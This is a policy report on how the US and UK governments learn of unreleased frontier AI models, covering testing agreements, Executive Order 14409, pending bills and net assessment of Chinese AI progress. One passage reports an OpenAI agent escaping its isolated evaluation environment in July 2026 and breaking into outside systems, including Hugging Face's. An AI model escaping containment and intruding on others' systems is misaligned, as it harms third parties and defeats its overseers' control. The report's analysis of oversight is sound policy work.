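In Britain, AISI tests models for biological and chemical risks, and the UK Health Security Agency responds to outbreaks. It is unclear whether AISI would tell the health agency about a worrying result before a model's release, or whether its agreements with developers would allow it to. In both countries, health officials seem to depend on a testing body choosing to warn them.

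### Detailed and coarse warnings

Testers have a reason to be careful about what they pass on, because a detailed account of how a model helps someone make a pathogen more dangerous could itself serve as instructions. Unlike a software flaw, the danger has no fix that everyone can install. In December 2011 an American advisory board asked two research groups to leave key details out of papers on making bird flu spread between ferrets. The board relented after the groups revised the papers, and both appeared in 2012. The same details could help people watching for dangerous mutations and people who might want to create them, and reviewers had to weigh both uses.

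Even a vague public warning can do harm. In a 1999 memo, Ayman al-Zawahiri, then a leader of Egyptian Islamic Jihad and later of al-Qaeda, wrote that he had become aware of biological weapons because his enemies kept expressing concern about how easy they were to make. Defenders can also reveal too much about their own weaknesses. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) calls for more than 80 per cent of DNA suppliers to screen orders and customers by 2030, but also for governments and companies to keep secret which suppliers might let a dangerous order through.

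A health agency can do useful work without the dangerous details. Suppose testers tell it only that models due for wide release in about five months can guide an untrained person much further through laboratory work with viruses. The agency could:

- check the expiry dates in its stockpile and reorder what is short;
- ask hospitals to send samples from unexplained severe infections for genetic sequencing;
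- test sewage more often at sites that already collect it;
- ask DNA suppliers to look harder at new customers and report suspicious orders sooner.

All of these fit within 150 days and cost little compared with an epidemic, so they could be worth doing even if only one such alarm in twelve were correct. They would also help against an ordinary flu season. The last would work better if AI companies shared signs of misuse too. The RAND report points out that someone who questions several models and splits orders among several suppliers may look harmless to each of them, and that no organisation can connect these activities alone.

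OpenAI gave the public roughly this kind of warning in June 2025, when it said it expected its coming models to reach its "High" level in biology. ChatGPT agent followed 29 days later. Without seeing any secret test, an agency that read the announcement would have had about as much notice as Executive Order 14409 now provides for hacking, but it would not have known which laboratory tasks the model made easier. A few cleared specialists at the agency would need to see the test results to decide whether to watch for new customers or for new ways of disguising DNA orders.

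## Does judging foreign AI progress require knowing the domestic frontier?

Governments also have to judge how their rivals' AI compares with their own. The answer affects how strictly the United States should limit exports of AI chips, and whether American companies could slow down without losing their lead. The Pentagon calls this kind of comparison net assessment, which means measuring the strengths and weaknesses of both sides. Officials cannot complete it without knowing what AI systems American laboratories have.

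### How Andrew Marshall compared rivals

Andrew Marshall, a RAND Corporation analyst, became the Pentagon's first director of net assessment in November 1973 and stayed until January 2015. The Department of Defense (2026) describes the director's job as comparing the standing, trends and future prospects of American military capabilities with those of other countries. Trends mattered because a country that is catching up poses a different problem from one that is falling further behind.

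Marshall looked for asymmetries, which a count of similar weapons would miss. The Soviet Union had very long borders to defend against aircraft. He argued that American bombers were worth keeping partly because they pushed Moscow into spending on radars and interceptors, which could not threaten the United States. He also asked how much Soviet forces cost. In the early 1970s the CIA thought they consumed about 6 to 8 per cent of the country's output. Marshall thought this was far too low, and in 1976 the agency roughly doubled its estimate. The new estimate implied that the Soviet Union would find it harder to keep paying for its forces, although their size had not changed.

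Marshall's assessments covered organisation as well as equipment. France, Britain and Germany all had tanks, aircraft and radios in 1940, but the German army had learned to use them together. In a 1992 study for Marshall's office, Andrew Krepinevich argued that new technology transforms war only when armed forces also change how they organise and fight.

For AI, Pruet and colleagues propose two national measures that would suit this method. "National Inference Compute" is the rate at which a country can produce model output of a given quality. "Compute Mobilization Latency" is the time between a government's decision to use the country's computing power for a national purpose and that power becoming available. Suppose that in a crisis one country could redirect five units of computing power to its armed forces after 60 days, while its rival could redirect three units after five days. The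 rival would have more available from day 5 to day 60, despite its smaller total. An analyst could estimate both measures without seeing an unreleased model.

### The office since 2025

On 13 March 2025, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Office of Net Assessment to close. According to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth orders disestablishing of Office of Net Assessment* (2025), his memo also gave the deputy secretary 30 days to plan how to rebuild it to fit Hegseth's priorities. Small Wars Journal (2025) reported that the department reassigned the civilian staff and sent the military staff back to their services.

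The closure saved little money. Krepinevich, in an article carried by the Washington think tank CNAS (2025), put the office's staff at about a dozen and its research budget at roughly $20 million. Less than three weeks after the order to close the office, Yang (2025) predicted in *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* that the Pentagon would concentrate on short-term priorities and get worse at analysing Chinese strategy, making miscalculation more likely.

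The Washington Post reported in October 2025 that Hegseth had restored the office in a downgraded form, with a smaller budget. In August 2026 the Department of Defense (2026) still listed the director's job among its former positions. That section also includes positions that have lost rank, so the listing does not necessarily contradict the newspaper's report.

The office's loss of rank may matter more than its loss of funding. Its influence had often depended on the director's personal relationship with the defence secretary, according to a New York Times report reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025). Donald Rumsfeld, for example, relied heavily on Marshall in the early 2000s.

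Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, now has part of the same task. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Realigns Innovation Offices* reports that a January 2026 memo put him in charge of the department's innovation work and told him to advise the secretary on whether the United States is gaining an advantage in the global technology competition. He will therefore be partly judging the results of his own work, whereas Marshall's office had no weapons programmes of its own to defend.

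### Why analysts might need the domestic side

The simplest argument is that measuring a gap requires knowing both positions. An analyst who knew everything about a Chinese laboratory still could not say how far behind it was without knowing what the best American laboratory's systems could do.

Domestic models also show what is feasible, and therefore what to look for abroad. The United States used its own nuclear tests in 1948 to practise detecting explosions from far away. In September 1949 an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust, which scientists identified as debris from the first Soviet atomic test. Similarly, if an American laboratory found that its model could weaken a widely used form of encryption, analysts would know to look for Chinese work on the same problem.

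A domestic laboratory can also report how much computing a capability took to develop. Suppose an American company used 100,000 chips for three months to train a model that can break into well-defended networks. A Chinese company with 25,000 similar chips would need a year to do the same computing. If it had found a training method three times as efficient, it would need four months. The American figure gives analysts a starting point, but they still need to learn about the other company's chips and methods.

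Domestic experience may also show which skills tend to improve together. Pruet and colleagues note that frontier models have usually improved at mathematics, coding and writing at the same time, so an analyst who sees a Chinese model improve sharply at mathematics has some reason to suspect gains in other skills. This inference would fail for what they call "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary in a few narrow areas. Much of the evidence about which skills improve together comes from released models, so analysts need access to unreleased models mainly to learn about skills that no released model has.

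### How far behind are Chinese models?

In September 2025, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost all of the 19 tests. Its lead was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where it solved over 20 per cent more. CAISI also found that AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions.

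CAISI later evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. It judged Kimi to be the most capable Chinese model up to then, but still behind the leading American models. In May 2026, CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the frontier, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5.

Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, measures how far a newly released model lags behind the frontier by finding when a frontier model first reached the same score. AISI has a separate estimate for cyber tasks.

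| Comparison | Who estimated it | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro behind the frontier | CAISI | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro behind the frontier | DeepSeek | 3 to 6 months |
| Chinese models behind American ones, average since 2023 | Epoch AI | 7 months |
| Open-weight models behind the frontier | Epoch AI | About 4 months |
| Open-weight models behind the frontier on cyber tasks | UK AISI | 4 to 7 months |

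Epoch AI's figure for open-weight models is lower than its figure for Chinese models partly because some open-weight models are American, and Meta's were among the best for part of the period. The disagreement over V4 Pro may come from the choice of tests, since CAISI included some, such as DualChem, whose questions are not public. But both sides have a stake in the result. DeepSeek wants customers, and in 2025 the US Commerce Secretary used CAISI's results to argue against relying on foreign AI.

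All these estimates compare publicly available models, so nobody needed access to an unreleased American model to make them. Because DeepSeek also publishes its weights, CAISI can run the models on its own computers and study them more closely than it could through a website.

For many defensive decisions, knowing what a foreign model can do is more useful than knowing how far it lags behind American models. If someone attacks a water company with a Chinese model, the company needs to know what that model can do to its network, and testers can find that out directly.

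### A gap with two hidden sides

The lag matters more for decisions about the race itself, and here unreleased models could change the answer. Suppose the best released Chinese model is eight months behind the best released American one. Each country's laboratories also have unreleased models that are some months ahead of their own releases:

true gap = public gap + American hidden lead − Chinese hidden lead

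| American hidden lead | Chinese hidden lead | True gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 1 month | 8 + 5 − 1 = 12 months |
| 3 months | 3 months | 8 + 3 − 3 = 8 months |
| 1 month | 5 months | 8 + 1 − 5 = 4 months |
| 1 month | 10 months | 8 + 1 − 10 = −1 month, so China is ahead |

Comparing only released models understates the American lead if American laboratories are hiding more progress than Chinese ones, and overstates it if Chinese laboratories are hiding more. Someone who sees only released models cannot tell which is happening.

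Access to American laboratories would remove only part of this uncertainty. Suppose the public gap is eight months, and analysts believe that the American hidden lead is between one and five months and the Chinese one between zero and six. The true gap could then be anything from three to 13 months. If they learn that the American hidden lead is exactly three months, the range narrows to between five and 11, but they still do not know whether the public figure is too high or too low. They could be sure it was too low only if the American hidden lead exceeded six months, the most they thought possible for China.

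Even so, the narrower range could change a decision. Suppose Congress is considering a three-month halt to American AI development, and Chinese companies would carry on at their usual pace. If the lead might be as short as three months, the halt could use up all of it, but if the lead is at least five months, at least two would remain.

American laboratories are probably hiding more than Chinese ones at present. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Chinese companies, by contrast, have mostly published their models quickly to win users, and they have fewer chips to run large models privately. If so, the true American lead is longer than the public one. But this inference relies on how Chinese companies have behaved so far, and outsiders might not notice if one began keeping its best model secret.

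Underestimating or overestimating a rival's AI progress could be dangerous. Pruet and colleagues warn that a state that knows too little about its rivals may become complacent, or may fear an imminent threat and attack first. The missile gap showed that an overestimate can also speed up an arms race. Better information has risks too, since it can give a government the confidence to start a fight it expects to win.

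### What the domestic frontier does not reveal

American experts in 1949 knew better than anyone what it took to build an atomic bomb. That July, American intelligence put the most probable date of the first Soviet bomb at mid-1953, but the Soviets tested a bomb eight weeks after that estimate. The Americans' knowledge of their own programme helped them recognise the Soviet test, but it had not enabled them to predict it.

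Domestic knowledge can also mislead analysts through mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival develops technology the way one's own side does. In 1969 an American naval attaché saw an unusual submarine at a shipyard in Leningrad. Some intelligence analysts came to believe its hull was titanium, but many American submarine experts doubted it because they thought titanium was too difficult and expensive to weld into a hull. The argument lasted for most of the 1970s. The analysts were right, and the submarine was faster than almost any in the US Navy.

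An analyst who knows American laboratories well could make the same mistake about China. He might look for a huge training run and miss a more efficient method that a company invented because it could not buy enough chips. He might also watch the most general models while the Chinese armed forces gained more from putting ordinary models into drones and factories. Marshall's habit of asking how the other side organised itself offers some protection against this if analysts study Chinese institutions as closely as American models.

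Some foreign progress may leave little trace. Satellites can photograph a missile site or the construction of a large data centre, but Pruet and colleagues point out that an advance made inside a small data centre may be practically impossible for an adversary to see. Analysts who know the advance is feasible know what spies and intercept stations should look for, but they still need to find evidence of it.

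Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, complicates the comparison further. It lets a developer copy some of a better model's skills without repeating all the research. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, another Chinese company, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Outsiders could not fully check the evidence because it came from Anthropic's own records.

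If distillation accounts for much of China's progress, China's lag depends partly on what American companies release. Chinese companies cannot query a model that stays inside a laboratory, so withholding models may slow them down. Anyone forecasting from the old lag would then expect them to catch up too soon. Distillation may also make a model look better than it is, because a model that has copied answers to common kinds of question could do well on familiar tests and worse on new ones.

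The records of these exchanges are a source of information about rivals. Anthropic said that when it released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Logs like these show which skills a foreign company wants and how quickly it reacts. They come from American laboratories, but officials could ask for them without learning anything about unreleased models.

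### What can Britain assess?

Britain controls no frontier laboratory. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. British officials can download and test Chinese open-weight models as easily as American officials can, but they can learn the size of the American hidden lead only if companies show them unreleased models or Washington shares what it knows. Otherwise, they would face the wider range in the example, from three to 13 months.

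Many British decisions depend more on the gap between the best model attackers can use and the best model British defenders can use. Suppose a comparable open-weight model appears eight months after an American company gives its new model to selected partners. A British bank among those partners has eight months to find and repair flaws before attackers can freely use a similar tool. A hospital that gets access six months after the bank has two months. British officials can use public evidence to estimate the best model available to attackers, and they can ask their own hospitals and banks which models they have. The American company, and perhaps the US government, largely decides how long the hospital waits.

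Britain can also assess its own weak points and how well its institutions use AI, neither of which requires a domestic laboratory. For example, Britain carries all its nuclear weapons on submarines and depends on those submarines being hard to find. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI speeding up research on undersea sensors tenfold from 2030, which would produce a century's worth of progress by 2040. Britain expects its next class of missile submarines to enter service in the early 2030s and to last for about 30 years. The Royal Navy can test how detectable its submarines are today, but knowing what unreleased models are already contributing to sensor research would help in judging how soon that might change.

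## How do the US and UK governments learn of unreleased models?

The American and British governments see unreleased AI models mainly because the companies that build them agree to show them. Britain has never legally required companies to report on these models, but the United States did for about a year. President Trump abolished that requirement in January 2025, and members of Congress have since proposed several ways to make access compulsory.

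### From a legal duty to voluntary testing

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, required the Commerce Department to collect reports from any company that was training a very large model or planned to. The threshold was 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ for a model trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous.

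This duty to report began before the model existed and applied whether or not the company meant to sell it, so officials would have heard about a large model even if it was never released. They would have learned less about what it could do, because the company ran the tests and the government saw only the results. The order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, and critics argued that a law for mobilising industry did not allow the government to demand information on an ongoing basis. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it never finalised the rule. Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office.

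The testing agreements remained in place because they had never depended on the order's reporting duty. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first ones in August 2024 with the centre that later became CAISI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier company. On 5 May 2026, CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), extended the arrangement to more of these companies when it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. According to MeriTalk, CAISI had also renegotiated the first two agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

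Evaluators from across government may join CAISI's tests, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group. An agency without testing staff can learn about a model this way if it has someone in the group.

Rosen and Covino complain that the agreements appear to cover only models that companies intend to release. CAISI's tests of unreleased models do not settle this complaint, because CAISI may have tested those models shortly before their release.

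The centre, now called CAISSI, still works by voluntary agreement with AI companies. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives it the lead on unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattack and biological and chemical weapons. Its role also includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, so the centre both evaluates the companies' models and defends their interests abroad. Because it needs the companies' consent to see their next models, it has some reason not to press them too hard about their current ones.

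### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Trump's Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, created a second channel, run mainly by security agencies. Section 3 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, works like this:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, with advice from other agencies, develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability and a threshold for calling a model a "covered frontier model".
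2. A developer may ask whether a model it is still developing passes the threshold. The NSA's director decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
3. If the model passes, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners.

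Under its final provision, the section does not authorise a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. Thirty days is also a maximum, and a company that offered two days, or none, would break no rule.

The 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, which may come long before the public gets the model. Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, and partners got it 42 days later, on 7 April. If the order had been in force and Anthropic had offered the full 30 days, the government would have got access on 8 March, about three months before the release of Fable 5, the first version for the general public. The gap would have been much shorter for GPT-6 Astra, which reached selected organisations on 3 September and subscribers soon afterwards. The government would have had access little more than 30 days before the wider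 release.

The Congressional Research Service warns that the scheme could miss a danger if a major developer declines to take part, agencies draw the threshold too narrowly, or the review is too short. It also warns that a federal store of sensitive details about models and cyber threats would attract attackers.

The White House told major developers that the testing programme would not include open-weight models, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*. Including them would be difficult in practice, because a company that publishes its weights may have no earlier release to trusted partners for the testing to precede, and Chinese companies, which make many of the best open-weight models, would be unlikely to volunteer. But nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after publication, so early access to these models is the hardest to replace with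 later action.

The agencies had until 1 August to design the framework. Three days later, Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand were still asking the White House to explain how it assessed frontier models, according to MLex's *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity on AI model assessment* (2026).

### Ninety days, fourteen or thirty

BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, reports that the May 2026 draft allowed a preview of up to 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14. Trump was due to sign that draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. He signed the 30-day version in private twelve days later.

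Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, thought Sacks had gained little beyond the shorter window, because Trump signed "practically the same document". The industry still feared that a voluntary system would later become compulsory.

A longer preview would have helped with slow defences. In the earlier example of a six-month defence against an attack that begins two months after release, 90 days' notice gives the government five months instead of three, which is still a month short. But a longer preview can also delay other defenders. If Anthropic had given the government Mythos Preview for 90 days before any partner, starting on the first day of internal use, the partners would have waited until 25 May. Mozilla would have started on Firefox's flaws nearly seven weeks later than other Glasswing partners did in April, unless the government had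 passed the flaws on. A 30-day preview would not have delayed the partners, because Anthropic took 42 days to give them access anyway.

### What the NSA wants

After the order, Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told an intelligence conference, "We want access to all the models." Defense One notes that "access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy inside a government network, or using one to test the security of classified networks. None of these requires an unreleased model, so such access may give officials no early warning.

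The NSA has reasons to want access to all unreleased models. A presidential memorandum of 5 June tells military and intelligence agencies to form "deep, proactive partnerships" with AI companies and to get the most advanced models to their staff without delay. An agency that uses a model every day will learn things about it that a 30-day test would miss. But a spy agency may prefer to keep a useful ability to itself, as the NSA did with the software flaw that WannaCry later exploited.

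Kosiba's remarks are good evidence of what the NSA wants, but he did not say whether any developer had shown the agency an unreleased model, so we cannot tell from them whether the preview scheme was working.

The government's other powers also affect how voluntary such a scheme is. In June, export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from public use (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis, and a legal technology company sued. The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of the month but said it "reserves the right to reevaluate". In the same dispute, another arm of the government cut off parts of the NSA from Mythos 5.

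In response, a company might show officials its models early to stay on good terms with them. Or it might tell them as little as it can, reasoning that they will not restrict a model they have not seen. A scheme that gathers information for defence works better if companies believe that sharing the information will not prevent them from releasing the model.

### Bills to make access compulsory

Congress has considered mandatory testing since at least 2025, when Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed that the Energy Department evaluate advanced models before deployment. The 2026 proposals differ most in whether they would let the government learn about a model without also giving it control over the model.

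| Measure | Who examines the model | When | Can the government stop a release? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | NSA and other agencies | Up to 30 days before partners get it, if the developer agrees | Not under this order | In force |
| Secure AI Development Act | NSA | From at least 21 days before release | No | Introduced in the Senate on 21 July 2026 |
| American AI Security Act | NSA | For 30 days before release, with a possible 30 more | Generally yes, until the developer follows the NSA's recommendations | Introduced in the House on 10 November 2026; in committee |
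| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private organisations | Continuously, with reports at least every six months | Yes, by emergency order, if a catastrophe is imminent | Introduced in the House on 23 July 2026; in committee |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft | Government auditors | Not settled | Perhaps, through the courts | Under negotiation in September 2026 |

The Secure AI Development Act follows the national security argument most closely. Senator Mark Warner introduced it as part of a wider package, and it is probably the measure that Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the SAFE AI Act. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) explains that developers would have to hand over the model's weights and the software needed to run it. The NSA could then test the model on its own computers without the company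 watching. But the developer would not need approval to release the model or be required to fix what the NSA found.

The bill defines a frontier model by what it can do, or could do after modification, rather than by the computing used to train it. A board at NIST would write and revise the tests. This definition should catch a small, specialised virology model that a computing threshold would miss. It also means that a developer has to know a good deal about its own model before it can tell whether the law applies.

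The law firm also noted that the bill does not say what happens if the NSA needs more than 21 days, how to settle a dispute over a result, or how a company would take part in a classified review. A developer that refused access could face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model was on the market. At that minimum, a month of fines would total about $3 million, a small sum for a company that spends billions on training.

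The American AI Security Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would give the government more control. MeriTalk reports that developers would give the NSA the model and information about its training, safety tests and planned deployment. The reviews would cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as hacking, which would fill the main gap in Executive Order 14409's coverage. Gottheimer argues that private testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers.

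His bill also lets a company go ahead if the government misses its deadline. This protects developers from a slow agency, but an agency with too few testers would let models through unexamined, and the process would still be legally complete.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced, would reach further into developers' internal work than the other bills. It would require large developers to send the Commerce Department a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models, normally at least every three months. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed outside organisation for assessments that cover internal use. The organisation's staff would have access to unredacted records, systems and employees.

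Three months is a long gap between summaries at the current pace of AI development. Mythos Preview spent 42 days inside Anthropic before partners received it. If the quarterly deadlines fell at random, there would be about a 46 per cent chance (42 ÷ 91) of one falling in that period, so officials would more likely than not have learned of the model from a press release before they received a risk summary. The bill's summaries also concern risk. A developer can judge risk to be low because its safeguards are good, even when the capability is new and someone else will soon have it without those safeguards.

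The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Secretary power over models that are never released. According to Crowell & Moring, an emergency order could restrict a model's development or internal use as well as its release. The bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November.

The text of the Senate negotiators' draft was not public when Semafor reported on it on 10 September. The draft would allow the Commerce Secretary to ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable care, and to send government auditors to test their products, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), Ya Libnan's repost of a Reuters report.

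Anthropic has offered Congress its own, narrower draft bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* relays a Politico report that the draft would give registered evaluators 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department if they found an imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The department could then ask a federal judge to halt the model, and no other agency could suspend it. Anthropic had an obvious interest in keeping other agencies from suspending models, having lost nearly three weeks of sales to an export control in June. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

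None of these measures looks likely to become law soon. Trump said in September that existing powers were adequate. Any bill the current Congress has not passed expires when it ends on 3 January 2027, and would have to be reintroduced. Democrats won majorities in the November elections, and Warner may chair the Senate Intelligence Committee, so proposals for mandatory access will probably return in some form. Trump would still have to sign any such bill, or two-thirds of each chamber would have to override his veto.

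### Britain's place in the queue

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) and told it to focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, rather than on bias or free speech. This changed the institute's public purpose more than its technical work, since it had tested models for cyber and biological risks from the start.

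The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of a government department and has no legal power to demand access to a model. Companies give it early access under voluntary agreements. The UK's National Security Strategy of June 2025 called for more sovereign capability in frontier technologies, but AISI still depends on American companies for access to the best models.

British access also depends on the American government. In September 2026 the press reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them. In a letter published that month, AISI said that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. This is consistent with the reports, but Anthropic might have restricted the model for its own reasons.

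In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was testing "the latest generation of models", including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, The Indian Express reported. Ministers had never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. Narayan named only Google's model, but the reported request had gone to OpenAI and Anthropic, so it is unclear from his statement how much access to those two companies' models AISI had recovered. He also said that a country that relies on someone else's technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

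If the British AISI has to wait for an American review to finish, it has less time for its own. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to partners 42 days after first using it. On that schedule, a full 30-day American review would leave AISI 12 days. Executive Order 14409 would allow this sequence without mentioning Britain, because American officials help choose the "trusted partners", who get access after the government's review.

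The US government can argue that it should test models before the UK does. Every extra copy or login is another opportunity for theft, and American officials may want to decide what a model's abilities mean before anyone else hears about them. But a second team of testers finds things that the first one misses. AISI's experiments with simulated company networks produced some of the best evidence of what Mythos Preview could do, which American defenders could use as easily as British ones.

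British officials can also learn of unreleased models through intelligence sharing. The NSA passed the undisclosed cryptographic discovery of late 2026 to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre through classified channels. Such sharing can work when the companies disclose nothing, but the US government decides what to share, so it gives Britain little protection if the US chooses to delay.

Parliament could make early access a condition of selling a frontier model in Britain, which might work for a model close to general release. A company that kept a model for its own staff in California would have no British sales of that model to lose, and an American export control could forbid the company to comply.

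### Models with no release date

Executive Order 14409 sets its time periods by counting back from a model's planned release date, and most of the mandatory bills do much the same. A model that a company never plans to release has no such date. Examples are the OpenAI model behind the 722 mathematics manuscripts and, since OpenAI shelved it, GPT-6.1 Astra. The order lets a developer ask about a model still "under development", so a company could come forward earlier if it wanted to, but the order gives it no incentive to.

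Companies sometimes tell officials anyway, as they did before the NSA's encryption notice of 2 December. But in that case they were reporting a particular discovery that they had already recognised as important. A general improvement in a model's ability to break into networks is much harder to recognise.

A law could instead apply from the day a company's staff first use a model. For Mythos Preview, that would have given the government a 42-day lead over the partners, compared with the order's maximum of 30 days and the minimum of 21 under Warner's bill. But laboratories produce many versions of each model, most of them barely different from the last, and an agency that received all of them would face the false-alarm problem on a larger scale. Limiting the rule to models that are clearly more capable than public ones, similar to what Charnock and colleagues want companies to disclose, would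 reduce the number but leave each company to judge which models qualify.

Testing before release also doesn't prevent harm that a model causes while the company is still testing it. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent that used two models, one of them an advanced internal prototype, escaped the isolated environment where the company was evaluating it and broke into several outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and software. OpenAI had "intentionally not enabled" some safeguards for the evaluation, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

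Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI accepted responsibility on 21 July. For at least those five days, Hugging Face could see the effects of an unreleased model without knowing the model existed.

Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that Daniel Ho, of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, had argued that testing before deployment is "not enough" and that Congress should also require reports when something goes wrong. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report a critical incident, such as the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control, within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if lives were at imminent risk. But the 72 hours begin only when the developer has good reason to believe that an incident has happened. OpenAI later said that on 20 July, about a week after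 the Hugging Face attack ended, it had linked its agents to the attack. It went public the next day, so it would have met the 72-hour deadline.

A deadline would make more difference when a company knows about an incident but delays reporting it. OpenAI learned in August 2026 of an intrusion involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and told the Australian government on 10 September. That was at least ten days later, more than three times the limit in the FRONTIER Act. The bill might not have helped Australia directly, however, because OpenAI's report would have gone to the US Commerce Department and any US state attorney general who had asked for such reports. One of them, or OpenAI itself, would still have had to decide to tell the Australian government.

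## Do governments act on the warnings they get?

Early knowledge of an AI model is useful only if someone acts on it. A warning may never reach anyone with the authority to act, or it may reach the right official when the government has no staff, money or supplies to act with. Officials may also act at once and choose badly. All of these failures have happened in recent years, and a law giving officials access to unreleased models would not by itself prevent any of them.

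### Can CAISSI and AISI use what they learn?

In late 2026 CAISSI, the US centre that tests AI models, had no permanent director to receive warnings, and the head of its parent institute was filling in. According to an Associated Press report carried by N+, a Mexican broadcaster, the centre hired a director in April and dismissed them within days, and the next director resigned after a few months.

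Two former officials told the news agency that CAISSI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This might get an alarming result to the president's advisers faster, and some people think it could bring the centre more money. But critics fear that the White House could change or suppress findings that the technology industry dislikes. An informal channel can also lapse when one person changes jobs.

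CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI. AISI says it has about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Anthropic spent $100,000 on its search for cryptographic weaknesses, so CAISSI's whole budget would pay for 100 such searches and leave nothing for salaries. Anthropic has promised government testers a large allowance of computing power, which would help but would make them depend on a company they are testing.

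Testing is also taking more work. Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that no standard process exists for testing how safely AI agents behave, even when they only book flights. A tester who checks only whether the agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake it made along the way. Testers have to examine every step, and CAISI has been losing staff.

Officials also had too few ways to handle software flaws. In a letter of 13 May published by the Office of Rep. Latta (2026), members of Congress asked the National Cyber Director for a plan because AI was finding more flaws than existing processes could handle. Three weeks later, Executive Order 14409 created a clearinghouse for flaws. The government was still setting it up in mid-June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), which also questioned how much cybersecurity talent the administration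 had left.

### What two pandemic rehearsals left undone

The American and British governments both rehearsed a flu pandemic in the years before COVID-19. From January to August 2019, the US health department ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise with other federal agencies, 12 states and many hospitals. In the scenario, a new flu virus spread from China and killed 586,000 Americans. Participants could not agree on which federal agency was in charge, and they found that the country could not quickly make enough masks and other supplies. A draft report recorded these problems in October.

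The first confirmed American case of COVID-19 came in January 2020, five months after the exercise ended. That was too short a time to build mask factories or refill a stockpile that had been low for a decade, but long enough to decide who would be in charge. The health department led the response at first, and the White House gave the job to the federal disaster agency only in March. In January 2022 Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, added the department's leadership of public health emergencies to their list of high-risk government work. They had made 115 recommendations on the subject since 2007, and 72 were still open. Some of these dated from the pandemic, so not all were warnings the department had ignored beforehand.

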